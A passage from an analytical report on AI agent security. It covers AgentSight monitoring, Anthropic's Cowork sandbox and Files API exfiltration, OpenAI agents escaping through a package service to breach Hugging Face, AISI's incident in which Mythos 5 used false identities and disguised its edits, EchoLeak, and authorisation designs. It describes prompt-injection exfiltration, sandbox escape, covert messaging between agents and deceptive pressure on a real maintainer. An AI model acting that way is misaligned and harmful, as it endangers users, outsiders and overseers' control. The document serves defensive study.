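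AgentSight then uses three clues to link a reply from the model to the events that followed it. It checks the process tree to see whether the agent started the program responsible, and it checks whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply. It also looks for matching text, such as a file name or web address that appears in both the reply and a system call's arguments. A second language model reads the linked record and writes an assessment with a confidence score.

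Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown on three programming tasks with Claude Code, running each task three times with the tool and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

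The average overhead is 2.9 percent, the basis for the paper's claim of less than 3 percent. Claude Code spends part of its time waiting for a remote model whose speed varies, so three runs can't measure differences this small very precisely, but the overhead appears to be low. The second model's analysis, which runs in the background, adds separate overhead.

The paper includes three test cases. In the first, a coding agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt, read the computer's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model judged that the agent's actions did not fit its task. In the second, AgentSight identified a research agent that kept repeating the same failed web search. In the third, six coding agents sometimes delayed one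 another by locking files the others needed.

These cases show that the links can be useful, but Zheng and colleagues report no rate of missed attacks or false alarms. AgentSight also observes actions without blocking them. If Lemkin's instruction about the freeze was in the conversation, AgentSight might have flagged a deletion as contradicting it, but the background analysis could easily have finished after the data was gone. For the two shop databases, AgentSight would need text in the record that identified shop-live as the live one.

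### When isolation hides the agent

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes how several kinds of isolation have performed in use. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, in a lighter sandbox that lets it read files but limits writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork, a product for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, with access to a folder the user selected.

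Anthropic found the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor dependable, but software it had written itself failed. Its network proxy for Cowork let stolen files through because they were going to an approved address. Outsiders also reported three flaws in Claude Code that let commands in a project folder run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed these by having Claude Code process the folder's settings only after the user agrees. It concludes that builders should be wary of custom components and rely on mature ones where they can.

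That is sensible advice, but the record doesn't prove that the mature components are unbreakable, because an attacker who can send files through an approved address has no reason to attack the hypervisor. Docker's default filter blocks the io_uring family of fast input and output calls because attackers could use flaws in them to break out of containers.

The virtual machine also caused a problem that Anthropic says it had missed. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. Their security teams asked why this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork. The virtual machine that isolated Claude also blocked the security software, which showed Cowork only as a single opaque process. An agent could read or alter every file in the selected folder, and the software could not monitor the programs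 doing it.

Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. It also notes that when planted text induces an agent to send data out through a permitted channel, the log records only a successful, authorised API call.

A company could instead put its monitor inside the virtual machine, but an intruder who took over the machine could then disable the monitor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum described this trade-off. gVisor's own monitoring feature may be a reasonable compromise, because the Sentry already handles the sandboxed program's system calls.

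Cowork has since become harder to monitor in one respect. Anthropic moved the agent's loop to the host because the whole product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Only the code that the agent executes remains in the virtual machine. A tool like AgentSight would now find the conversation with the model on the host and the resulting system calls in the guest, under a different kernel. It could still try to match them by time and text, but the process tree it relies on would stop at the virtual machine's boundary.

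## Network allowlists and the services behind them

Most agents need some network access to do their work. Cowork can't function without calling Anthropic's servers, and coding agents often have to download software packages. Operators therefore give many sandboxes an egress allowlist, a list of the outside destinations that software in the sandbox may contact. The sandbox blocks all other outgoing traffic.

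### What an approved domain permits

A proxy, a program that relays outgoing connections, usually applies the allowlist. Software that needs an encrypted web connection first gives the proxy the name of the host, such as api.anthropic.com. If the name is on the list, the proxy opens the connection and relays the encrypted data in both directions without decrypting it. The proxy can record the host's name, the time and the amount of data, but as in the gym case, encryption hides the rest of the request, including the credential and any attached files.

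A single host can offer many functions. AWS's database host accepts requests to list databases and to delete them, so an allowlist that approves the host permits both. AWS still checks the credential, but that protects only the account the credential belongs to. An attacker can also have an account on a large public service. If an agent presents the attacker's key, the service treats the request as the attacker's own and would normally accept an upload to the attacker's account.

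Some services on an allowlist will also fetch a web page or forward data when a customer asks. An agent can use such a service to exchange data with a host that isn't on the list, while the proxy records only a connection to the approved service.

Anthropic used to think of Cowork's allowlist as a filter on destinations. After an outsider reported that files could leave through an approved address, Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better seen as a "capability grant", because an attacker may be able to use any function behind an approved domain. A reviewer of the list therefore has to work out everything that a stranger with an Anthropic account could do at Anthropic's address, which is harder than deciding whether Cowork may contact Anthropic. The answer may also change whenever Anthropic adds a function.

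### Files sent through Anthropic's own API

In the reported attack, the user had given Cowork access to a folder containing a malicious file, which held hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the attacker's key to upload them through Anthropic's Files API. The proxy allowed the upload because api.anthropic.com was on its allowlist, and the files went to the attacker's Anthropic account.

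The virtual machine still kept Claude away from the rest of the computer, and the proxy still blocked unapproved hosts. Cowork kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, where Claude could not leak them. But the attacker had supplied a key, so the upload didn't need those credentials and went through what Lampson calls a legitimate channel.

An ordinary upload and the theft would have looked like this to three possible checks:

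| Where the check runs | Ordinary upload | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy that reads only host names | Approved host | Approved host |
| Anthropic's servers | Valid credential, file stored in the matching account | Valid credential, file stored in the matching account |
| Proxy that has the session's own token and can read the request | Credential matches the token | Credential does not match |

Anthropic's servers can read the whole request, far more than the original proxy could. But a request with the attacker's key looks like a developer storing a file in their own account, which the Files API is meant to allow. The servers have no information that the request came from inside someone else's virtual machine. Anthropic says it put the fix on the user's computer because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other API client.

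The fix is a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and can read it. Anthropic issues each virtual machine a session token with limited permissions, which it can revoke without affecting the user's other credentials. The new proxy passes only requests that carry this token. It also blocks headers (labelled fields at the start of a request) that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

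This proxy only compares one credential with another, so it doesn't have to determine whether an attacker has deceived Claude or whether a file is confidential. A deceived Claude can still upload the wrong file, but not to an account tied to the attacker's key.

This case shows that a check should not always sit as close as possible to the damage. The gym's booking software had the ownership record that Andrew's computer lacked, but here the useful information was on the user's computer, and a check next to the attacker's storage account would not have had it.

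The check has to happen before the request joins the traffic of Anthropic's other customers, but it does not have to run inside the virtual machine. Another program on the user's computer could do it if that program had the token and could decrypt the traffic. A proxy inside the virtual machine is also presumably easier to attack than the isolation mechanisms outside the guest's kernel, which would survive an agent taking full control of the virtual machine. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Cowork, and only two of them are outside that kernel.

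The repair also protects only one service. If a company let its agents contact a file-sharing site too, an attacker could try the same trick with an account there. A token for Anthropic's API would not stop this, so the company would need a separate account check for that site.

### A theft that a plain block would have stopped

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tried to trick a colleague as an attacker might, by emailing them a ready-made prompt and asking them to run it. The colleague started Claude Code with the prompt. Most of it looked routine, but the set-up steps included instructions to read the file containing the colleague's AWS credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times.

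That figure comes from repeating a single prompt. It shows that Claude's compliance with that prompt wasn't a one-off, but it doesn't measure how often Claude would obey other malicious requests.

Claude's defences against planted instructions depend heavily on what the user wants. In this exercise the user supplied the instructions, and nothing in the conversation showed that the user had been tricked. Employees sometimes have good reasons to ask an agent to read credentials or contact an outside service. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

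The credentials were going to an address unrelated to the employee's work, so an ordinary allowlist would have blocked them without interpreting the prompt. In the Cowork case, by contrast, the host name did not help distinguish harm from normal work. The right layer to guard depends on where that difference appears, and sometimes it appears at a low layer such as the network.

An allowlist of host names would still have let the credentials through if the prompt had told Claude to send them to an approved service, using a key to the attacker's account there. Anthropic therefore also recommends blocking the agent's access to the folder that holds the AWS credentials. This works for any destination, but it would also prevent Claude from doing tasks that need those credentials.

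Anthropic writes that the model layer could not have helped in either case because there was nothing unusual to catch. This is convincing for the phishing exercise but less so for Cowork, where the instructions came from a file rather than from the user. Defences against prompt injection are designed to catch such instructions and might have caught these, though Anthropic is right not to depend on that.

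After the exercise, somebody posted the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack. A colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the prompt could reach agents that nobody had meant to test. Staff added a distinctive piece of text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### The package service at OpenAI

The tests behind the Hugging Face incident used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's sandboxes for these tests had a tighter rule than an allowlist of public websites. They could reach only an internal package service, JFrog's Artifactory. According to OpenAI (2026), this service fetched packages from public registries and kept copies, so it could make requests to the internet that the sandboxes could not.

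According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first used a flaw in the service to reach the internet in late May, during training. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the service, and their activity made it unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed a credential that many sandboxes had shared, blocked the functions with known flaws and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the service again, using a flaw that nobody had known about.

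On 9 July, an agent tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound filter blocked the connection. The agent then used the package service to send requests on its behalf, and those reached the internet. The service had become a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can use.

The agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their tests. They exploited flaws in its systems and used login credentials that its users had left exposed online. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one group of its computers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system before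 it knew whose model was responsible. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

Most of this happened because a boundary failed, which better containment could have prevented. For example, an allowlist on the service's own outgoing traffic would probably have blocked the first site the agents reached after the rebuild, a public bug tracker unrelated to installing packages.

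*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats network proxies and tool gateways as parts of one reference monitor, provided that together they check every relevant action and nothing can bypass them. It also requires any part that an agent can reach to withstand deliberate attack, as a kernel must withstand system calls from a hostile program. OpenAI's package service was part of its security boundary in this sense, even though its purpose was to supply software. Patching the known flaws and reopening the service therefore risked the agents finding another. OpenAI eventually removed the service from this research environment.

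The message board that the agents built in the package service is closer to a layer mismatch. They started it without a software flaw, using a valid credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages to leave notes for one another. After the July rebuild, they put messages in the names of folders. A rule about which credentials may create files or folders does not stop a permitted credential from being used this way. A stricter service might have blocked all writing by agents, if they could still have installed packages. The board also contributed to the later damage, because an agent posted the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users there for agents in other runs to use.

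The mismatch was even clearer in May, when agents in an unrelated training task had permission to browse the web through a controlled cache. They found exposed Hugging Face credentials, used them to set up a small relay program on the site, and sent a Google search through it. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. The agents reached Hugging Face through a permitted channel and used its ordinary hosting functions to run the relay. Blocking the whole site would have stopped them, but it would also have cut off models and datasets that other tasks might need.

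The July breach was harder for OpenAI to notice because the damage was to another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own products and customers' data were unaffected. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious scanning in the research environment on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The alert that started OpenAI's response came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced its breach. Separate activity by agents against OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered that alert. Investigators linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach the next day, when they found the company's credentials among the agents' files.

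### Open internet access at the AI Security Institute

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes a case at Google similar to Anthropic's, in which a Gemini model had internet access by mistake during a test. The model used a guessed password and exposed credentials to enter the systems of three real organisations. Google said the model stopped each time, but by then it had already gained access. More generally, Raftari points out that a network connection carries no information about whether an agent is authorised to attack the system at the other end.

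The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access in a test described in its *Incident Report*. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and AISI wanted them to be able to download tools, as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the model developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems.

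AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's intended scope against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in 9 of that model's 43 runs.

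In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where developers share and edit code. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

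The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some of the agents' other actions had limited effects. Agents also sent files to strangers, planted instructions for other people's AI coding tools, and left accounts and materials that later agents found and used. A member of the public who was suspicious of one piece of code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

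The sandbox protected AISI throughout, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's systems. But the attempted harm was to people outside, whom the agents could reach through a connection that AISI had deliberately provided. Some of those attempts also relied on persuasion, which can be delivered in an ordinary message.

The incident came to light on 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Mythos 5 had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July. If the agent had contacted GitHub without Tor, its traffic might have gone unnoticed, because the test involved downloading tools and visits to GitHub were expected.

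AISI gives several reasons for the agents' behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led agents to believe they could not solve it within the rules. Nobody had told them to avoid real people. These factors don't fully explain what happened, because some agents went outside the test even when they had the instructions needed to solve it properly.

AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test in simulation, examined the model's reasoning and asked it questions about what the test allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The study found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were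 particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

These are simulations of an unusual test, so they don't show how often such attacks would happen in everyday use. They do weaken the reassuring explanation that the model lacked the information to recognise real people, because it could often answer a direct question correctly and still take the wrong action. Explaining the test's limits better might have reduced the number of attacks, but AISI could not have relied on that to prevent them all. AISI (2026) therefore holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

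An allowlist would have solved only part of the problem. It could have blocked Tor and the file-transfer service that the agent used to contact strangers. But an agent that downloads security tools may well need GitHub, which also lets users create accounts, post comments and propose changes to other people's software. To allow only downloads, a filter would have to tell these uses apart inside encrypted traffic. AISI could instead download tools in advance and give the agents no internet access, but it might leave out something they need.

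AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring that runs during the tests and changed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It has since resumed most of its testing, and internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

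## Valid credentials and tool calls

When a request gets past the network, the service that receives it usually checks the request's credential and what it permits. This check may not show who wanted the operation, so the program making the request can be a confused deputy, as OpenAI's package service was.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The problem got its name from an accident in the 1970s. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX, and a customer could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

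The compiler also collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX. Staff therefore gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and specified it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

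The compiler was a confused deputy because its authority came from two sources, the customer who ran it and the special permission for SYSX. It should have opened the output file with the customer's authority, but it had no way to specify which authority the operating system should use.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other people's directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse to write in SYSX either, because someone with proper access might want output there. Banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when staff added the permission.

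Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing records would not have a capability for those records, and so could not give one to the compiler.

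### The same mistake with an inbox

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence, in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox and one of the emails contains a prompt injection.

| Step | Tymshare's compiler | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| The job | Compile a customer's program | Summarise a user's invoices |
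| Extra authority | Permission to write anywhere in SYSX | Access to a credential that can make payments |
| Outsider's input | The name of the billing file | Text in an email that asks for a payment |
| The mistake | Opens the file with its own permission | Passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit |
| The check | Operating system confirms the permission | Payment service confirms the credential |
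| The harm | Lost billing records | A payment the user never wanted |

The agent's version is harder to fix. The compiler had separate pieces of code for the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could give each piece its own capability. A language model receives the user's request and the email text together, and either can influence the next tool call. Programmers can check a database query against a fixed grammar, but an email has no grammar that separates information from instructions.

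Surapani and colleagues write that a strict capability system would make the confused deputy impossible. This is true if the agent has no capability to make payments while it reads the inbox. If it has one, injected text may cause the model to use it, and the system will allow the payment.

### Why the usual checks pass

Suppose the payment service authenticates every caller, issues tokens that expire after ten minutes, and limits the agent's token to the payments endpoint. The injected payment passes all three checks. The caller is the company's agent, and it acts seconds after reading the email, while the token is still valid. The company gave it access to that endpoint so that it could pay real invoices.

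Short-lived tokens mainly protect against theft, because a stolen copy soon stops working, but in this example nobody has stolen anything. Revoking the token afterwards may not help either. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that revocation doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted and can't recall information that has already reached someone.

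More elaborate credentials have similar gaps. With a proof-of-possession token, the caller must also prove it holds a secret key. This makes a copied token useless on its own, but a deceived agent has the key and can still pass the check. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act on a user's account at another service, describes permissions as scopes. A scope such as email.send normally doesn't specify the recipient or the content.

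Sometimes the user did set those limits, but the software lost them. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records both the summary and the recipient. The system then issues a credential with general permission to send mail. The mail service can validate this credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

Zhou and Zhang write the requirement as E ⊆ P, which means that everything the credentials and checks allow (E) must fall within what the user approved (P). In the example, the user approved one message to one person, but the credentials and checks allow any message to anyone. Successful runs don't prove that the condition holds, because an agent may have far too much authority and never use the excess.

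### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Software searches these sources for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Only authenticated employees can use Copilot, and it draws on material the employee asking is allowed to read.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract some of this material by sending a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse it as a case study. In outline, the attack worked like this:

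1. The outsider sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business text and contained instructions.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and the search retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. The model followed the instructions and put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically, which sent the address and the details in it.
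5. The request went to a Microsoft Teams service, which fetched the outsider's address on the browser's behalf.

The employee did not have to click on anything, or even open the email.

Some of Microsoft's safeguards failed here. A classifier that looks for prompt injections passed the email, which read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Ravia considers such text inherently hard to detect, though not impossible. Another filter, which removes outside links from Copilot's answers, did not recognise one link format. This was an ordinary bug that a better filter could fix.

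Other safeguards worked as designed. The outsider never logged in to Copilot, and the employee was entitled to read everything that leaked. The page also let the browser load images only from listed domains, which included the Teams service. This was a layer mismatch, because the browser could use the list to check that the request was going to Microsoft, but not whether Microsoft's service would forward it to a stranger. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak "a complete failure of the AI system's isolation mechanisms", which is too strong, since the login and file permissions held throughout.

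The chain had two confused deputies. Copilot used the employee's access to internal material on behalf of the outsider, and the Teams service then used its place on the approved list. Ravia similarly compares this to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to fetch protected data for it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. The flaw's entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, reproduced in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5, partly because Microsoft counted the damage as reaching beyond the vulnerable component and the database did not. The register lists no known exploitation, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. EchoLeak therefore shows only what an attacker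 could have done.

The pattern also appeared outside Copilot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send out data from a connected Gmail inbox. The outgoing request started on the provider's servers, so monitoring software on the user's computer or at their company might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another command-injection flaw in Copilot that could disclose information. Microsoft had already fixed it and did not list it as exploited.

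Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping text from outside senders separate from internal documents in the prompt, and restricting what the model may do with the outside text. They acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. An employee who asks whether a supplier's latest offer fits the budget needs an answer based on both the supplier's message and internal documents.

### Putting more of the task into the permission

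Permission can apply to a particular record and amount. A company might let its agent pay invoice 4471, up to £1,200, to the account already on file for that supplier. An endpoint check considers only whether the agent may make payments. This check also considers the invoice, amount and recipient, so it would reject a payment to a stranger's account. The ownership check missing from the gym's software is a simple version of this.

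Zhou and Zhang survey several systems that work this way. Progent applies rules to the arguments of each tool call (the values the agent fills in) and requires approval before the agent's permissions can grow. ToolFence also checks where sensitive values came from, so it could reject an account number copied from an email even if the number looked normal. All such checks depend on an accurate description of what a tool does. If a tool starts forwarding data to another company without a change to its name or arguments, a rule about the arguments would still allow the call.

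A task-scoped token ties an agent's authority to one job, so a check on the token can take into account why the agent received that authority. An endpoint check normally can't. A token for summarising invoices doesn't work for payments, even if the same agent is allowed to pay invoices in another job. The weak point is deciding what permissions each job needs. Some systems use a model to match the user's request to a set of permissions, and Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for more permissions than the user intended. It is safer to decide the permissions before the agent reads anything from outside.

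Delegation can also be designed so that authority can only narrow. An agent often passes part of its work to other agents, each of which should receive only the authority its part requires. Macaroons, a type of token, enforce this with a keyed hash H, a function whose output nobody can calculate without the key. The service starts with a secret key K and computes a signature s₀ = H(K, token identifier). Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction c₁, such as "read only", by computing s₁ = H(s₀, c₁) and passing on s₁ in place of s₀. The recipient can add more restrictions in the same way, but can't remove one because it can't recover s₀ from s₁. To verify the token, the service recomputes the signature from K and checks every restriction listed in the token.

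The final service therefore receives the limits set at each earlier step and the identity of the last caller. If the invoice agent had passed a read-only token to the finance agent, the payment service would have refused the payment. But the invoice agent might still hold the broader token, and a successful injection could make it pass on that one, so ordinary software outside the model should narrow the token's permissions.

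Another option is to keep credentials away from the agent altogether. In a design called SUDP, which Zhou and Zhang also cover, the user approves a standardised description of one operation, and a custodian holds the credentials and carries out an operation only if it matches that description. Unlike an endpoint check, the custodian can compare the request with what the user approved. This also prevents the agent from leaking a key or finding one it shouldn't have, as happened in the deletion at Railway. An intermediary that forwards whatever the agent asks for would protect the key but could become another confused deputy.

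Even a precise credential doesn't show what other agents have done. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who authorises one purchase. The user's agent delegates to two others, each with permission to buy one item, and both make a purchase. A retry after a timeout can cause the same mistake if the first order went through. To prevent this, agents need a shared record in which they reserve the purchase before making it, in a single step that only one agent can complete.

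### How far training the model helps

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and measured attack success rates have fallen substantially in some settings. Anthropic reported a success rate of about 0.1 percent for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, and 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier failures. VentureBeat reports figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) does so for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

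| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, added safeguards | up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1 | about 0.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100, adaptive | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 per scenario, adaptive | 2.09% |
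| Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario, adaptive | 0.41% |

These tests used different attacks and settings, so the table isn't a ranking. For Opus 4.6, the setting mattered more than the safeguards. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, which is closely related to Fable 5, had the best result yet on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. But Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on Anthropic's own coding and computer-use safety tests.

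A good score covers only the attacks in the test. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code in a mode where an automatic safety check replaces most requests for human approval. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that product that worked in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of attempts. Even if the firm's 720 runs had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent for attacks of the same kind.

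The risk from a low attack success rate depends on how many attacks an agent faces. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1 percent, this chance is 9.5 percent after 100 attempts and 63 percent after 1,000.

Anthropic's figure of 5 to 6 percent for Opus 4.7 is lower than the 9.5 percent the formula gives. One likely reason is that attempts on the same scenario are not independent, because attacks fail every time in some scenarios and succeed easily in others. The Opus 4.6 figures fit this explanation. At 17.8 percent per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but about a fifth of the attacks on the graphical interface still failed.

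Suppose an agent reads four hostile emails a day (an invented figure) and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success. The company should expect about one and a half successful attacks a year, or about four a day if it runs 1,000 such agents. These averages hold whether or not the attempts are independent. An attacker can also send another email at almost no cost and reuse wording that has worked.

Surapani and colleagues conclude that training should be the first filter and a separate check should make the final decision. They argue that a trained model complies only with some probability, that nobody can verify its behaviour on every possible input, and that it leaves no record of a policy decision. Training still reduces the number of bad requests that reach the later check, and it may stop some that the check would approve, such as an email to a permitted recipient with the wrong attachment.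 Training also reduces the number of successful attacks, while a check that enforces a £1,200 limit on each payment reduces the loss from each attack.

### The cost of precise permissions

People use agents partly because they don't want to plan every step. An agent may find out only halfway through a task which file or service it needs, so nobody could have listed the right permissions at the start. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent stops or keeps asking for approval, and Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead people to approve them mechanically. Hardy saw a similar problem at Tymshare long before agents. By his last count, the company's rule for opening a file needed fourteen logical operators. Each new permission had made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction had broken a program that people used legitimately.

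Zhou and Zhang accept that permissions are hard to specify in advance, but argue that the agent's choice of plan affects how many it needs. Suppose an agent can write a report by processing approved records locally or by sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. If both reports would be good enough, the agent should choose the local plan. In their notation, it should look for a plan π whose required permissions A(π) lie within the permissions G that it already has, and ask for more only if it finds no such plan.

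They also suggest authorising work in stages. The user first allows a limited search, and the agent uses the results to propose a plan and request any further access. One approval could cover several related tool calls if they stay within what the user agreed to. The agent could also settle some details without asking. If the user has approved sending a report to a partner company's contact, the agent can look up the contact's name in a trusted directory. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to send a copy to someone else, the agent would need new approval from the user.

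Surapani and colleagues propose varying the controls with the risk. An agent could do low-risk reading with a narrowly scoped token and a log, the service would check medium-risk operations, and a person would approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The approval request should show the recipient, the data involved and the sources that influenced the action, and should let the person narrow the permission as well as accept or refuse it.

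These replies are sensible, but many are still proposals, and there is little evidence of how useful AI systems remain when they are applied. Surapani and colleagues say the field has no agreed way to evaluate such controls. They want tests to count wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Zhou and Zhang call for benchmarks that accept any authorised plan and record when a control rejects one.

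Staging and risk tiers also tend to treat reading as safe. In EchoLeak, the employee only asked a question, but Copilot had to read the outsider's email and the company's files to answer it. An approval step for payments, deletions and outgoing messages might never have been triggered, because the data left when the browser tried to load an image.

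## Permitted actions that are harmful in combination

Suppose an agent is allowed to read a private file and send messages, and needs to do both for its work. A check on each call alone can correctly approve either action. But if the agent reads the file and then sends its contents to an outsider, the file has leaked even though no call broke a rule. EchoLeak similarly combined permitted reading with a permitted image request.

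### Rules about earlier steps

An obvious remedy is a monitor that records what the agent has already done. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) uses almost the same example, a policy that forbids sending anything after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in a "no file read" state, where it allows everything. The first file read moves it to a "file read" state, where it blocks all sending.

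This rule stops the leak, but it also blocks an agent from emailing a colleague about lunch after reading a public price list. A more precise rule has to specify which sources are sensitive and which destinations are risky.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested rules of this finer kind in *ToolGuardian*. In one case, an agent uses one tool to query a database and another to update a project on GitHub. Both tools are harmless, and the task permits both calls. ToolGuardian classifies the query as a sensitive read and the update as an external change. It blocks the workflow because the read comes before the update and no exception allows that combination. The published rule checks only the order of the calls, so it would also block an update that contained nothing from the database.

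The test had 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps. Ravindran and Deochake built three versions of the checker, one as a logic program, one in ordinary code and one using a language model. With complete rules, each version judged all 20 scenarios correctly. When they removed the rules about combinations from the ordinary code, it still judged all 12 single calls correctly but allowed four harmful workflows. The language model judged only 15 of the 20 scenarios correctly when it had the same facts about the tools but no explicit rules.

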